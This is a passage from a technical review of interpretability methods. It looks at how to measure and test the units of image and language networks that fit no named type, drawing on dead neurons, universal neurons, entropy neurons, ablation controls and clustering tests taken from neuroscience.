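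Counting matched units can miss most of what training does. Between the first two rows of the table, the leftover group shrank by only six percentage points, while the number of distinct concepts more than doubled. The problem is even clearer in the fourth layer early in training, where MIT CSAIL lists 166 of 384 units above the cut-off. Only 57% of the units are left over, but the matched units cover just 20 concepts, and a great many of those units are labelled "grass".

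Among networks with labelled training data, those trained on scenes detected more distinct concepts than those trained on ImageNet objects. In a count based on human labels, reported in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, 151 of 256 units near the top of a scene-trained network were object detectors, compared with 59 of 256 in an object-trained network. These counts don't give the share of leftover units, because a unit that isn't an object detector may still detect something else, such as a texture.

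Here too, the concept list may favour networks trained on scenes. Broden draws heavily on images of scenes and merges labels into everyday words. ImageNet distinguishes many breeds of dog, and *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) reports that dog detectors were the most frequent kind in networks trained on ImageNet. Units for different breeds can match only Broden's label "dog", so together they count as one concept. The advantage of scene training is consistent across both methods, but its size depends on the list.

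Training on objects as well as scenes made little difference in the third layer, the only one with comparable counts. With both, 110 of 384 units matched, compared with 101 for scenes alone, so the leftover shares were 71% and 74%.

### Deeper and wider image networks

Zhou and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that units matched in the last convolutional layer of each of the five designs. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But ResNet's layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided each count by the number of units, VGG came first.

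Neither measure gives the leftover share, because ten grass detectors count as one concept. In the scene-trained AlexNet, 99 units (39%) match a concept, but they cover only 61 distinct concepts, or 24 per hundred units overall. A wide layer with many duplicates could have few concepts per unit but a small leftover group.

Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of an AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy changed little, but they found many more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. If the width doubles and the number of concepts stays the same, the number of concepts per unit halves whether the extra units are duplicates or match nothing, so this ratio doesn't show how many units match nothing.

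Changes in the training procedure are easier to judge because the architecture and width stay almost the same. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it helps the network rotate its representations during training. That would fit the rotation experiment, but they did not test the explanation. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and still had the most concepts, so the ranking of designs reflects several influences and is weak evidence about which design has the most leftover units.

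### Neurons that recur across training runs

A concept list favours networks whose training resembles the list. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this with their "universal" neurons, which recur in models trained from different random starting points. To find them, they recorded activations on 100 million tokens and calculated each neuron's excess correlation:

ϱᵢ = (1/|*M*|) Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(*i*, *j*) − maxⱼ ρ̄(*i*, *j*) ]

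*M* is the set of four other models. For each of them, ρ(*i*, *j*) is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of the other model, and ρ̄(*i*, *j*) is the correlation between neuron *i* and a random mixture of the neurons in one of that model's layers. If a neuron's correlation averages 0.8 with its best counterparts and 0.2 with the best random mixtures, the excess is 0.6.

The subtraction appropriately corrects for chance matches. A search through a wider model has more candidates and will find a better match by luck, but this raises both terms of the subtraction. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no cut-off is principled.

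By this rule, 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT2-medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. (The count of 1,253 universal neurons in GPT2-medium works out to 1.27%.) The leftover group therefore makes up about 96% to 99% of the neurons in each model.

Model size alone can't explain the share of universal neurons in all three models. Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT2-small, 36,864, but its universal share is close to that of the larger GPT2-medium. The difference between the two GPT-2 models could still mean that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues mention this possibility and point out that OpenAI had found fewer neurons with good descriptions in larger models.

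Two other differences may contribute. GPT2-small has more near-duplicate neurons, judging by their weights, and each duplicate counts separately if it has a counterpart in the other models. The shares also cover all of a model's layers, while neurons that detect a single word, the most common universal type, are mostly in the first two. Those two layers make up a sixth of GPT2-small but only a twelfth of GPT2-medium. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers, though, so depth doesn't fully explain the difference either. Comparing more sizes within one family, with several seeds for each size and separate figures for each layer, would help settle the question.

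Universal neurons also have larger weights than other neurons and a strongly negative bias, which keeps them off most of the time. The inputs of the other neurons follow a bell curve, which makes these neurons look rather like the units of a rotated layer. This doesn't prove that they are mixtures, since a neuron that tracks a single graded property, such as how formal a text is, could have the same distribution of inputs.

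### Dead neurons in OPT

The clearest effect of scale is on dead neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) covers Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal texts and other material through the models and counted the neurons that never activated. OPT uses the ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, and they could count dead neurons without choosing a cut-off.

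Larger models had more dead neurons. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, so an average for the whole model would have hidden how concentrated they were.

The comparison is mostly fair because the models come from one family, and Voita and colleagues applied the same rule to the same text for all of them and reported figures for each layer. Chance is a minor concern, since an untrained ReLU neuron should be active on about half of its inputs. The rise with scale therefore reflects a real difference in how often neurons activate.

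It is less clear that the silent neurons do nothing. A neuron that activates on average once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of staying silent for 20 million. If it activates once in 10 million, the chance is 14%. A large model with many neurons for very rare patterns would therefore look just like one with many useless neurons. Voita and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They also found that large models have more neurons dedicated to particular words, which makes very specialised neurons plausible. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that detect one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. Testing the silent neurons on a much larger and more varied text would show how many of them ever activate.

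The version with 350 million parameters breaks the pattern, as it had no dead neurons although both smaller and larger versions did. It normalises the residual stream after each attention and neuron layer, while the others do so before. Voita and colleagues think this explains the exception, though with only one such model the evidence is limited. If they are right, the placement of normalisation can affect the number of dead neurons more than a large change in model size.

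Scale also changed which named types existed. Voita and colleagues identified neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text. In most of the smaller models, the most common kind of these neurons switched on and off at regular intervals, so a few together could indicate the exact position. The larger models had none of this kind. Researchers who defined their types using a small model would find one of them empty in a large model, and might miss whatever had replaced it.

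These counts don't apply to most newer models. Activation functions such as Swish and GELU (a similar smooth curve used in GPT-2) almost never output exactly zero, so researchers would have to choose how close to zero counts as dead. A Llama model with no dead neurons by the rule used for OPT might still have many that rarely affect its output.

### Weight classes in twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze applied their weight-based classes to 12 models with gated neurons, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma-2-9B. The rule is the same for every model and needs no text, so the choice of test data can't affect the result. Random vectors in models this wide almost never reach a cosine of 0.5, so chance has little effect either.

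In Llama-3.2-3B, about 75% of the neurons are in the leftover class, orthogonal output, compared with 54.6% in OLMo. Between half and three quarters of this gap comes from the conditional enrichment class, which contains 35% of OLMo's neurons but only 20% to 25% of Llama's.

The 20-point difference remains when both models are measured the same way. But many of Llama's orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters that extend across the cut-off. If OLMo's clusters are centred slightly further from zero, many more of its neurons will pass the cut-off, even if the neurons in both models work in much the same way. Comparing the full distributions of cosines would show whether the models differ in kind or only in degree.

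Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo also differ in size, training data and other respects, so the gap between their leftover shares can't be attributed to any one difference. Gerstner and Schütze plotted the other ten models layer by layer and found that all 12 have many conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers and tend towards depletion in the last few. The leftover share therefore varies with depth. In layers 7 to 11 of Llama-3.2-3B, it falls to about 50%, which is closer to OLMo's overall figure than to Llama's own.

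The pattern is different in models with older activation functions. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers. OPT has a similar tendency, with over 80% of its word-detecting neurons, which are in the first half of the network, pushing the model away from the word they just detected. Voita and colleagues measured these neurons' effect on the vocabulary, not the angle between their weights, so they may not all be depletion neurons by the newer definition.

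The leftover shares of gated neurons and older, ungated ones are not directly comparable. A gated neuron avoids the leftover class if either its gate or its input vector is close enough to its output vector, while a GPT-2 neuron has no gate vector. If researchers sorted OLMo's neurons by the input–output cosine alone, as they would have to for GPT-2, the proportional change neurons would join the leftover group and raise its share from 54.6% to 61.4%. A gated model could therefore have a smaller leftover group than an older one just because its neurons have an extra vector.

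### Image filters that reduce to eight shapes

In some image networks, researchers can replace every spatial filter with one of a few standard shapes. These networks use depthwise filters, each applied to a single channel's grid of activations, and a separate step then mixes the channels at each position. Earlier work grouped millions of trained depthwise filters and found a few clusters, which resemble a Gaussian (a smooth, round blob) and its derivatives.

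A further search used ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an image network with 6,624 depthwise filters of 7 × 7 numbers each. An autoencoder produced candidate shapes, and the researchers replaced each learned filter with the closest candidate, whose values could be rescaled and shifted to fit. They then removed the least important candidates one by one, and accuracy stayed stable until eight were left.

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, tested whether simple mathematical shapes could stand in for these eight. Four of the filters respond to differences between neighbouring positions (one each for up, down, left and right), two respond to broader horizontal or vertical changes, one sharpens the image and one blurs it. The ideal filter for a broad horizontal change is the derivative of a Gaussian *g* with width σ:

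*h*(*x*, *y*) = −(*x*/σ²) × *g*(*x*, *y*; σ)

For this shape, the variance of the filter's absolute values should be exactly twice as large horizontally as vertically. In the learned filter, it was 3.85 horizontally and 1.85 vertically, a ratio of 2.08.

With the eight idealised filters, the network was almost as accurate on ImageNet as with filters learned from scratch. Letting training adjust the widths improved accuracy only marginally. The best replacements had the same spatial spread as the learned filters. Replacements that Lindeberg and colleagues chose to minimise the numerical difference from the learned filters did less well, so a closer numerical match doesn't always preserve function better.

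This method assigns every filter one of eight shapes, even if none fits well. Unlike most forced choices, it also allows a test of what the assignment loses, because accuracy should have dropped if a large share of the filters had an important shape outside the eight. A useful control would be to try eight arbitrary filters in the same network. If the channel-mixing weights can adapt to almost any set of filters, the result is less specific to these shapes than it looks.

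The leftover group is also tiny because the units are simple. A depthwise filter has 49 weights and one input channel, while a neuron in InceptionV1 combines many channels. Deep in a network, a filter for horizontal change might operate on a channel that responds to fur, but it would have the same type if the channel responded to brightness. The eight types describe how the network combines neighbouring positions but not what it detects there.

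It is also unclear how far the eight shapes extend to other networks and training data. The researchers who found them proposed that depthwise networks tend towards the same shapes whatever the dataset or architecture, but the replacement test covers only one reduced ConvNeXt design. For ordinary 3 × 3 filters, *CNN Filter DB* (2022) lists one design, DenseNet-161, trained separately on datasets that range from handwritten characters to small photographs, with about 719,000 filters in each trained network. Sorting these filters by the same rule would isolate the effect of the training data much better than comparing different networks.

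### Counts of language-specific neurons

The effect of training data should be clear in language models, because a model trained on little Thai would probably form few neurons for it. Most counts, including those for the two Llama models, can't show this effect, because the 1% quota of Tang and colleagues fixes the total in advance. There can still be real differences in how the selected neurons are divided among languages, but these also depend on which languages are tested.

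Suppose a neuron activates on 60% of French tokens, 50% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of five other languages. Its entropy is 1.05. If researchers leave out Spanish, the entropy falls to 0.64, and the neuron looks much more specific to French. A study with several Romance languages could therefore find fewer French neurons than a study with only one, even in the same model.

Using the same text doesn't fully solve the problem when models split it into tokens differently. If one model treats a Thai word as a single token and another splits it into four, a neuron that activates once per word is active on 100% of that word's tokens in the first model and 25% in the second. Researchers could count words or sentences instead of tokens.

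Fixed conditions avoid the quota, but using them to compare models requires the same care. The rule that Chen and colleagues used to find shared neurons requires a minimum change in the model's output, and the same minimum is stricter for a model whose outputs are smaller numbers. Dividing the change by the typical size of the output would make the rule more comparable across models. To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would also need models with the same architecture and vocabulary but different mixes of languages.

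## Testing whether the group has a function of its own

The size of a leftover group, even when measured fairly, gives no information about what its members do. Several tests can help, and it makes sense to start with those that need little computing time, because a few days of reading may rule out a shared function before anyone runs experiments that remove units. Before any of these tests, researchers should exclude the units that nobody examined and the units that never activated, since both would dilute the results.

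### Labelling a random sample

In the invented layer, 480 neurons activated but matched no type. Suppose researchers choose 100 of them at random, spend an hour on each and find that 12 respond to German. The best estimate is that German neurons make up 12% of the group. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 20%, by a standard formula for proportions:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

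Here *p* is 0.12, *n* is 100 and *z* is 1.96. The group therefore probably contains between 34 and 95 German neurons. (The true range is slightly narrower, because the sample covers a fifth of the group.)

This sample is evidence against the whole group having one function, because nearly all 100 neurons should then have fitted one description. It also justifies adding a type for German. But a type may exist without appearing in the sample. If a type has 15 members, as the high-low frequency detectors do, a sample of 100 from 480 neurons misses them all only 3% of the time, but a sample of 100 from 4,800 misses them all 73% of the time.

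In a sample of 768 Llama Scope latents, 10% had no discernible pattern, which gives an interval of about 8% to 12%. That interval covers only sampling error. Labelling errors can be much larger, as when people found patterns in sentences selected using random directions in BERT.

Researchers can estimate the labelling error by mixing in decoys, such as random combinations of neurons, along with some neurons that they already know respond to German. The labellers shouldn't know which are which. If they call 4% of the decoys German and recognise 80% of the known German neurons, then

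observed share = 0.80 × true share + 0.04 × (1 − true share)

and an observed share of 12% means a true share of about 10.5%.

### Splitting the data in half

A description of a unit is useful only if the unit behaves the same way on new data. Researchers can check this without any descriptions. They divide the data in two, calculate each unit's response pattern in each half, and see whether a unit's two patterns are closer to each other than to any other unit's. With 480 units there are 960 patterns, so a random guess would pick the same unit's other pattern about once in a thousand tries.

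Schneidman, Bialek and Berry, in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, ran this test on 21 cells from the retina of a salamander. They showed the retina the same 20 seconds of flickering light 100 times. By the traditional method, 19 of the cells belong to a single class, "fast OFF", whose members fire when the light dims. To compare two cells *i* and *j*, they measured how much one response reveals about which of the two cells produced it:

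*D*(*i*, *j*) = average over moments *s* of JS[*P*(*r* | *s*, *i*), *P*(*r* | *s*, *j*)]

*P*(*r* | *s*, *i*) is the probability that cell *i* gives response *r* at moment *s*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Herbst and colleagues also used to compare experts. Merging the most similar cells step by step then showed that the 19 fast OFF cells formed at least five subclasses, though without sharp boundaries.

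Next, they split each cell's recordings into two sets of 50 repeats and treated the 42 halves as separate cells. Each half's nearest neighbour was the other half from the same cell, and with one exception the first merges in the clustering joined these matching halves. Cells in the same subclass were therefore still distinct. For more than 80% of pairs of cells, about three spikes were enough on average to tell the two apart.

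If a leftover group passes this test, its members behave consistently, but they need not have anything in common. The test is also much weaker for artificial networks. A real neuron's responses vary from one repeat to the next, so agreement between the halves is informative. An artificial neuron normally gives the same response every time it processes the same text, so researchers have to use different texts for the two halves. Even a neuron with random weights would usually pass, because its weights are the same for both. The test can still detect a lack of data. If a neuron activated on only a dozen tokens, its two patterns may look different, and a label based on them would be little better than a guess.

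Clusters of units should be repeatable too. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, trained networks to predict how real neurons respond to images or films. Each neuron gets its own list of weights, which summarises its function, and an extra term in the training loss pulls these lists into clusters. They repeated the training with three random seeds and compared the clusters using the adjusted Rand index:

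ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

Two clusterings agree on a pair of neurons if both put the pair together or both keep it apart. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The index was 0.96 for marmoset retinal cells, which have well-established discrete types. Although Nellen and colleagues also trained the model on cells that responded reliably but matched no known type, they calculated the index using only cells of known type. The 0.96 is therefore no evidence about the retina's own leftover group.

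Nobody knows how many types of neuron mouse visual cortex contains, or whether it has discrete types at all, so Nellen and colleagues tried cluster counts from 5 to 60 in steps of five. The index should peak at the true number of types, if there is one. The index was about twice as high as with ordinary clustering but had no clear peak, and they concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum.

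When they made the extra term stronger, the clusters looked better separated on a two-dimensional map, but the index stopped improving and the predictions of the neurons' responses got worse. The extra separation seems to have come from erasing real differences between neurons, so someone who looked only at the map might have mistakenly reported new types.

### Measuring the angles between neighbours

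Most clustering algorithms produce clusters whether or not the units form any, so researchers also need a test that can come out negative. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, introduced one for neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, an area involved in many kinds of behaviour. The test is called PAIRS, for "projection angle index of response similarity". *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, which applies it to 2,380 cells from another area, describes these steps:

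1. List each cell's responses in every condition and at every moment, then reduce the list to eight numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Each cell is now an arrow in eight dimensions.
2. For each cell, find the nearest neighbours and average the angles to them. The median over all cells is θ_data.
3. Do the same for 10,000 sets of random arrows, which gives θ_random.
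4. Calculate PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random.

The index is near 0 when the cells are spread out like random arrows, and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters in which every cell has close neighbours. For the 2,380 cells, it was between 0.67 and 0.70, whether the calculation used two neighbours per cell or 39.

The random arrows in step 3 give the test's null distribution, the results to expect if there are no clusters. In PAIRS, they are equally likely to point in any direction, which is often unrealistic because units usually vary more along some dimensions than others. Suppose there are two dimensions, and units vary five times as much along one as the other. Even if the units form a single smooth cloud, their arrows point mostly near the longer axis, and a large set of them has an index of about 0.5. If the eight dimensions in the example had unequal variances, as principal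 components normally do, those differences may account for part of the index of 0.67.

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) used a revised test, ePAIRS, in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. The test draws its random arrows from a cloud with the same elongation as the data. They found clear clusters in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, which matched variables such as reward size and the animal's confidence in its decision. By contrast, Raposo and colleagues had found no evidence of categories in the parietal cortex, where the neurons' properties were randomly distributed.

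The difference between the tests doesn't explain the opposite answers. In a review, *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) note that PAIRS makes it harder to conclude that neurons are randomly mixed, while ePAIRS makes it harder to conclude that they are not. So each team got the answer that was harder to get with its own test. Other evidence also gives some support to both answers. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* reports no systematic relationship between two properties of neurons in a nearby parietal area. In the orbitofrontal cortex, Hirokawa and colleagues found that the neurons connected to the striatum carried a single variable.

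However, a cluster doesn't have to correspond to one function. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* describes two independent ways of clustering neurons in the rat's lateral orbitofrontal cortex, one based on the timing of responses and the other on responses to different kinds of trial. The two methods agreed well on two of the clusters, but Kaufman and colleagues note that researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster.

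A negative result is harder to interpret, because the test loses power as the number of dimensions grows. Among 480 random vectors in 768 dimensions, a vector's nearest neighbour is typically about 84 degrees away, and the members of a loose cluster may be barely closer. Kaufman and colleagues recommend a power analysis. Researchers can do this by planting artificial clusters of known size and tightness in random data and counting how often the test finds them.

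Varied preferences also don't show that a group is organised. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) shows that a model with random connections reproduces many features of recordings from the parietal cortex of mice. Random connections could also make individual leftover units look selective.

Researchers have also applied ePAIRS to small recurrent artificial networks of 512 neurons, trained on tasks from neuroscience. These networks allow a more direct test as well, in which researchers describe the neurons' weights by a single smooth distribution, draw a new set of neurons from it and check whether the new network can still do the task. The new networks could still do some tasks, but not those that required different responses to the same input in different contexts, so those tasks depended on distinct subpopulations. *Early selection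 of task-relevant features through population gating* makes the same kind of comparison for a network that imitates the auditory cortex, and also reports a non-random structure.

The absence of a cluster in a leftover group can be informative, as with the missing cluster at the origin of the weight-based scheme. Researchers can then sort the units again by another reasonable rule and check which results still hold. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* when they dropped the assumption, made in an earlier analysis of mice, that each neuron encodes one variable. The differences between layers of the cortex did not depend on that assumption.

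### Removing the group

If many units in the sample fit one description, or the units form a cluster, the next step is to remove them all and see what the model can no longer do. The result means little without control groups. For each unit in the group, a control group should contain a random unit from outside it that matches on several properties:

- **Layer.** Later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so the same error can matter more or less depending on where it occurs.
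- **Activation rate.** Removing a unit that is active on most tokens changes more predictions. The random neurons in the deactivation of shared language neurons were not matched in this way.
- **Weight norm.** This is the length of a unit's weight vectors. A unit with large weights adds more to the residual stream each time it activates.

Matching one unit to one unit also keeps the groups the same size. If *b* of *m* control groups cause at least as much damage as the leftover group, the probability of such a result by chance is about

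*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*)

With ten control groups, this can't be lower than 9%, however large the group's effect is. With 99, it can reach 1%.

#### Backup components

A group can have a function even if removing it does no harm. Gurnee and colleagues point out that networks may have redundant paths, which complicate ablation studies. If the backup is outside the leftover group, removing the whole group won't reveal it. To look for backups, researchers can remove the group and a suspected backup, separately and together, and compare the losses *L*:

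compensation = *L*(both removed) − *L*(group removed) − *L*(backup removed) + *L*(nothing removed)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the full model, 2.0 without the group, 2.1 without the backup and 2.9 without both. Removing the group alone seems harmless, but removing it when the backup is also gone raises the loss by 0.8, so the backup was compensating for that amount. Any two large removals can together raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so this calculation also needs matched controls.

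Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They studied three induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. To switch a head off, they made it attend only to the start of the text. Switching off one of them greatly reduced the activation of one neuron in the last layer. Switching off either of the others alone made little difference, but switching them off together with the first reduced the activation further. As controls, they used six heads that were in the same two layers and similarly inactive on average but did not respond to repetition.

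Kaufman and colleagues mention that researchers could still decode an animal's position after discarding all the place cells, the neurons that respond to particular locations. The remaining neurons also carried information about position, though this doesn't prove that the animal used it.

#### General damage

Removing enough units of any kind makes a model worse at everything, so the pattern of damage matters more than the amount. Researchers can remove the group, measure the loss on many kinds of text, and compare the pattern with what happens when they remove the control groups. They can also divide the group by layer or by cluster and remove each part separately. The parts should all affect the same kinds of text if the members share one function, and different kinds if the group is a collection of small types.

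The result is most ambiguous when removing the group worsens predictions on all kinds of text. The units may have nothing in common except that the later layers don't work properly without them. But they may also share a function that applies to every prediction, which only a test of how they work can show.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons have a function of this general kind. Stolfo and colleagues note that Katz and Belinkov had already observed such neurons but had not linked them to the model's confidence. Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered them independently by looking for neurons with large weights, which they reasoned should be important because training penalises large weights. Most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT2-medium just responded to the start of the text. The neuron with the 15th largest weights, in the last layer, was more surprising because its direct effect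 on the token scores varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. A rule that sorts neurons by the tokens they promote would leave it in "other", and it might even seem to do nothing.

The neuron works through the normalisation step just before the unembedding matrix. Leaving out some learned adjustments, this step replaces the residual stream *x* with

(*x* − mean(*x*)) / √(variance(*x*) + ε)

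where ε is a tiny constant. Suppose a neuron adds a large amount to *x* in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. The addition has no direct effect on any score, but it raises the variance, so the division shrinks everything else. If the denominator doubles, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities change from about 87%, 12% and 2% to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, and the model becomes less confident.

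Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at various values. Higher values greatly increased the denominator and the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Their 20 control neurons came from a set that excluded the tenth of neurons with the largest weights, so the comparison couldn't show whether other neurons with equally large weights would have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledged that fixing an activation doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron.

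Stolfo and colleagues used a better test on six such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. They measured two effects for each neuron, averaged over 25,600 tokens:

- **Total effect:** the absolute change in loss when they fix the neuron at its average activation.
- **Direct effect:** the same change when they also hold the denominator at its original value.

The share of the effect that passes through the denominator is then 1 − direct/total. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it.

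Stolfo and colleagues picked the six partly for their large weights, so the random neurons are again an imperfect match. Their analysis of the whole layer is more convincing. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix maps about 12 of the 768 directions in the residual stream to nearly zero, and the six neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output in those directions also had the largest share of their effect through the denominator. The pattern was broadly the same in six other models, including LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B.

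One experiment tested how the model uses the neurons on 100 stretches of text, each 100 tokens long and followed by a copy of itself. The model is normally very confident during the second copy. Keeping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average for the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. This slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is correct, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong. Two of the other entropy neurons had a slight effect in the opposite direction, so neurons of this type don't all do the same thing in a given situation.

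Stolfo and colleagues used the same approach to find another new type of neuron in Pythia 410M. They held constant the part of the scores that reflects how common each token is, rather than the denominator, and this removed a substantial part of some neurons' effects. They called these neurons "token frequency neurons" because they move the predictions towards or away from the plain frequencies of tokens.

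### The GPT-2 membership-testing heads

A proposed type can also shrink when researchers add controls. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, suggested that four attention heads in GPT-2 small test whether the current token has already appeared in the text. He compared them to a Bloom filter, a compact way for a computer to record which items it has seen. A Bloom filter never misses an item that it has recorded, but it sometimes gives a false alarm for a new one. The false alarms become more common as it fills up:

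false-alarm rate ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

Here *n* is the number of items, *m* is the number of bits of storage and *k* is the number of bits each item sets.

Balogh wrote 100 sets of sentences. In each set, one sentence repeated a word, such as "doctor", one used a synonym in place of the repeat, and one repeated nothing. Four of the 144 heads attended to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word at least 51 times as strongly as to a comparison word. The next highest ratio was 2.7, so any cut-off between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four heads as the cut-off of 3 that Balogh used. An untrained model with the same design had no such heads.

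The fourth head, L3H0 (head 0 in layer 3), seemed to fit the formula very well because its false alarms increased with the number of different tokens in the text. But the texts with more different tokens were also longer, and the result changed when Balogh kept every text at 200 tokens. The table gives the share of new tokens that caused a false alarm, which he defined as more than 10% of the head's attention going to the earlier text.

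| Different tokens in the text | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Like ordinary heads, L3H0 attends to earlier text whether or not that text contains the current token, and Balogh withdrew the head from the type. L0H1 and L0H5 clearly distinguish new tokens from repeated ones.

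L1H11 is a weaker case. Balogh reports a perfect fit to the formula, but three of the five measurements are at 100% and the formula has two adjustable quantities, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. L1H11's preference for repeated words in the sentence test (53 times) was also hardly higher than the withdrawn head's (51 times).

Removing the heads did not support the idea that they specifically detect repetition. When Balogh replaced the output of all four original heads with its average, perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Setting the output to zero had the opposite effect: perplexity rose by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and practically didn't change on the others. Balogh considers the average the better replacement, and the controls for the zero version varied too much to be useful. With averages, the rise on sentences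 with a repeated word minus the rise on those without was −3.7 percentage points for the four heads and −0.5 for ten control groups from the same layers, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The heads evidently do something the model also needs for text without repetition.

The three remaining heads were also not new, as they rank first, second and fourth among the "duplicate-token heads" that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 small with a task involving repeated names. Balogh extends that type by showing that these heads respond to repeated tokens of many kinds. He also counts 34 membership-testing heads in three other models, but he appears to have used the criteria that L3H0 met, so some of the 34 might fail the fixed-length test.

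### What each reading predicts

Together, the tests can distinguish the five readings of a leftover group. A real group is likely to be a mixture, so researchers should compare both the whole group and each cluster or labelled subset with the table. If a type emerges, it is also useful to check whether it recurs across seeds. The table leaves out the split-half test because consistent units would pass it under every reading.

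| Reading | Close labelling of a sample | Angles between neighbours | Removing the whole group | Sorting by another reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared function | One description fits most units | Small, with one main cluster | More damage than matched groups, with the same pattern for every part of the group, unless there are backups outside it | Most units stay together |
| Many undiscovered types | Several descriptions fit a few units each | Small, with many clusters | Various faults with no common theme | The small clusters survive |
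| Mixtures of known types | Two or more existing descriptions fit each unit | Close to random, unless the same mixtures recur | Partial damage to abilities that the named types support | Units move between several named types |
| No function | No description predicts the effect of a unit on the output | No particular pattern | No damage, even with suspected backups removed as well | Units have no effect, whatever their new type |
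| Artefact of the sorting rule | Existing descriptions fit, but less strongly | Small between leftover units and units of named types | The same kinds of damage as removing the named types, but probably milder | Many units join the named types |
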